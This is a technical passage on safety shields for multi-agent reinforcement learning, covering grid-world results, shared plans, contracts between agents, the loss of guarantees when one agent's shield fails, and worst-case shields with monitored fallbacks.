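The table shows results for agents that choose at random from their masks on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles. An agent with a viewing distance of 0 sees only its own cell and the rough direction of its target.

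| Agents | Viewing distance | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3, no shield | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

These figures are for the more permissive of two shields. The stricter one never failed, but it mostly kept the agents from moving. With two agents, both reached their targets only about 5 per cent of the time.

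A shared plan can make up for missing observations. In another example from Yang and Yoshida, two agents' observations don't change as they move, so a shield that relies only on current observations can't help them. Yang and Yoshida gave the shields a fixed sequence of safe states that leads both agents to their targets. Each shield only has to count the steps, and a model checker confirmed that the agents never collide and the shields never fail.

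### When one agent ignores its shield

The soundness proof for contracts applies only while every agent chooses from its mask. Suppose the contract binds Bob to 0, but his shield has crashed and he chooses 1. Alice's mask contains 1, and if she chooses it, they collide even though she and her shield have followed the contract. The proof doesn't cover this collision because (1, 1) lies outside the certified rectangle.

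Even a breach that causes no immediate harm can end the guarantee for the whole team. The contract's masks are defined only inside the winning region, and one forbidden action may take the team out of it, after which no agent has a mask.

Ordering the promises limits how many agents lose their guarantee when one ignores its shield. In the line of cars, each car relies only on the cars behind it. If the fifth car from the rear ignores its shield, the theorem still covers the four cars behind it, as long as the fifth car does nothing that the model rules out. The cars further ahead lose their guarantee, because the sixth car relied on the fifth not to hit it, and the seventh relied on the sixth.

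A worst-case shield's guarantee doesn't depend on what the other agents do. Its designer treats them all as the opponent in a safety game and computes the safe set for one agent alone. In the example, Alice's worst-case mask contains only 0. If she uses it, (1, 1) can't occur whatever Bob does, so Bob doesn't need a shield. But Alice has to give up the joint action that Bob's promise made available, because any mask that let her choose 1 would be unsafe if he broke that promise.

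The shield against the patrolling adversary in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* is a worst-case shield. Its guarantee holds only if the agent starts in its worst-case safe set, which can be empty, as in the earlier examples with hostile trolleys. A worst-case shield also covers only harm the agent can prevent by itself. Alice's shield can keep her away from Bob and Carol, but it can't stop them from colliding with each other.

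A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the agents follow a contract and giving each a worst-case shield to fall back on if a monitor detects a broken promise. This works only if the agent is still in its worst-case safe set when the promise is broken. In Pressure Plate, if a helper walks away while the runner is in front of the first door, the runner can switch to the mask that keeps it out of the doorways. If the runner has already gone through, the door closes behind it and the safety rule is broken before any fallback can act.
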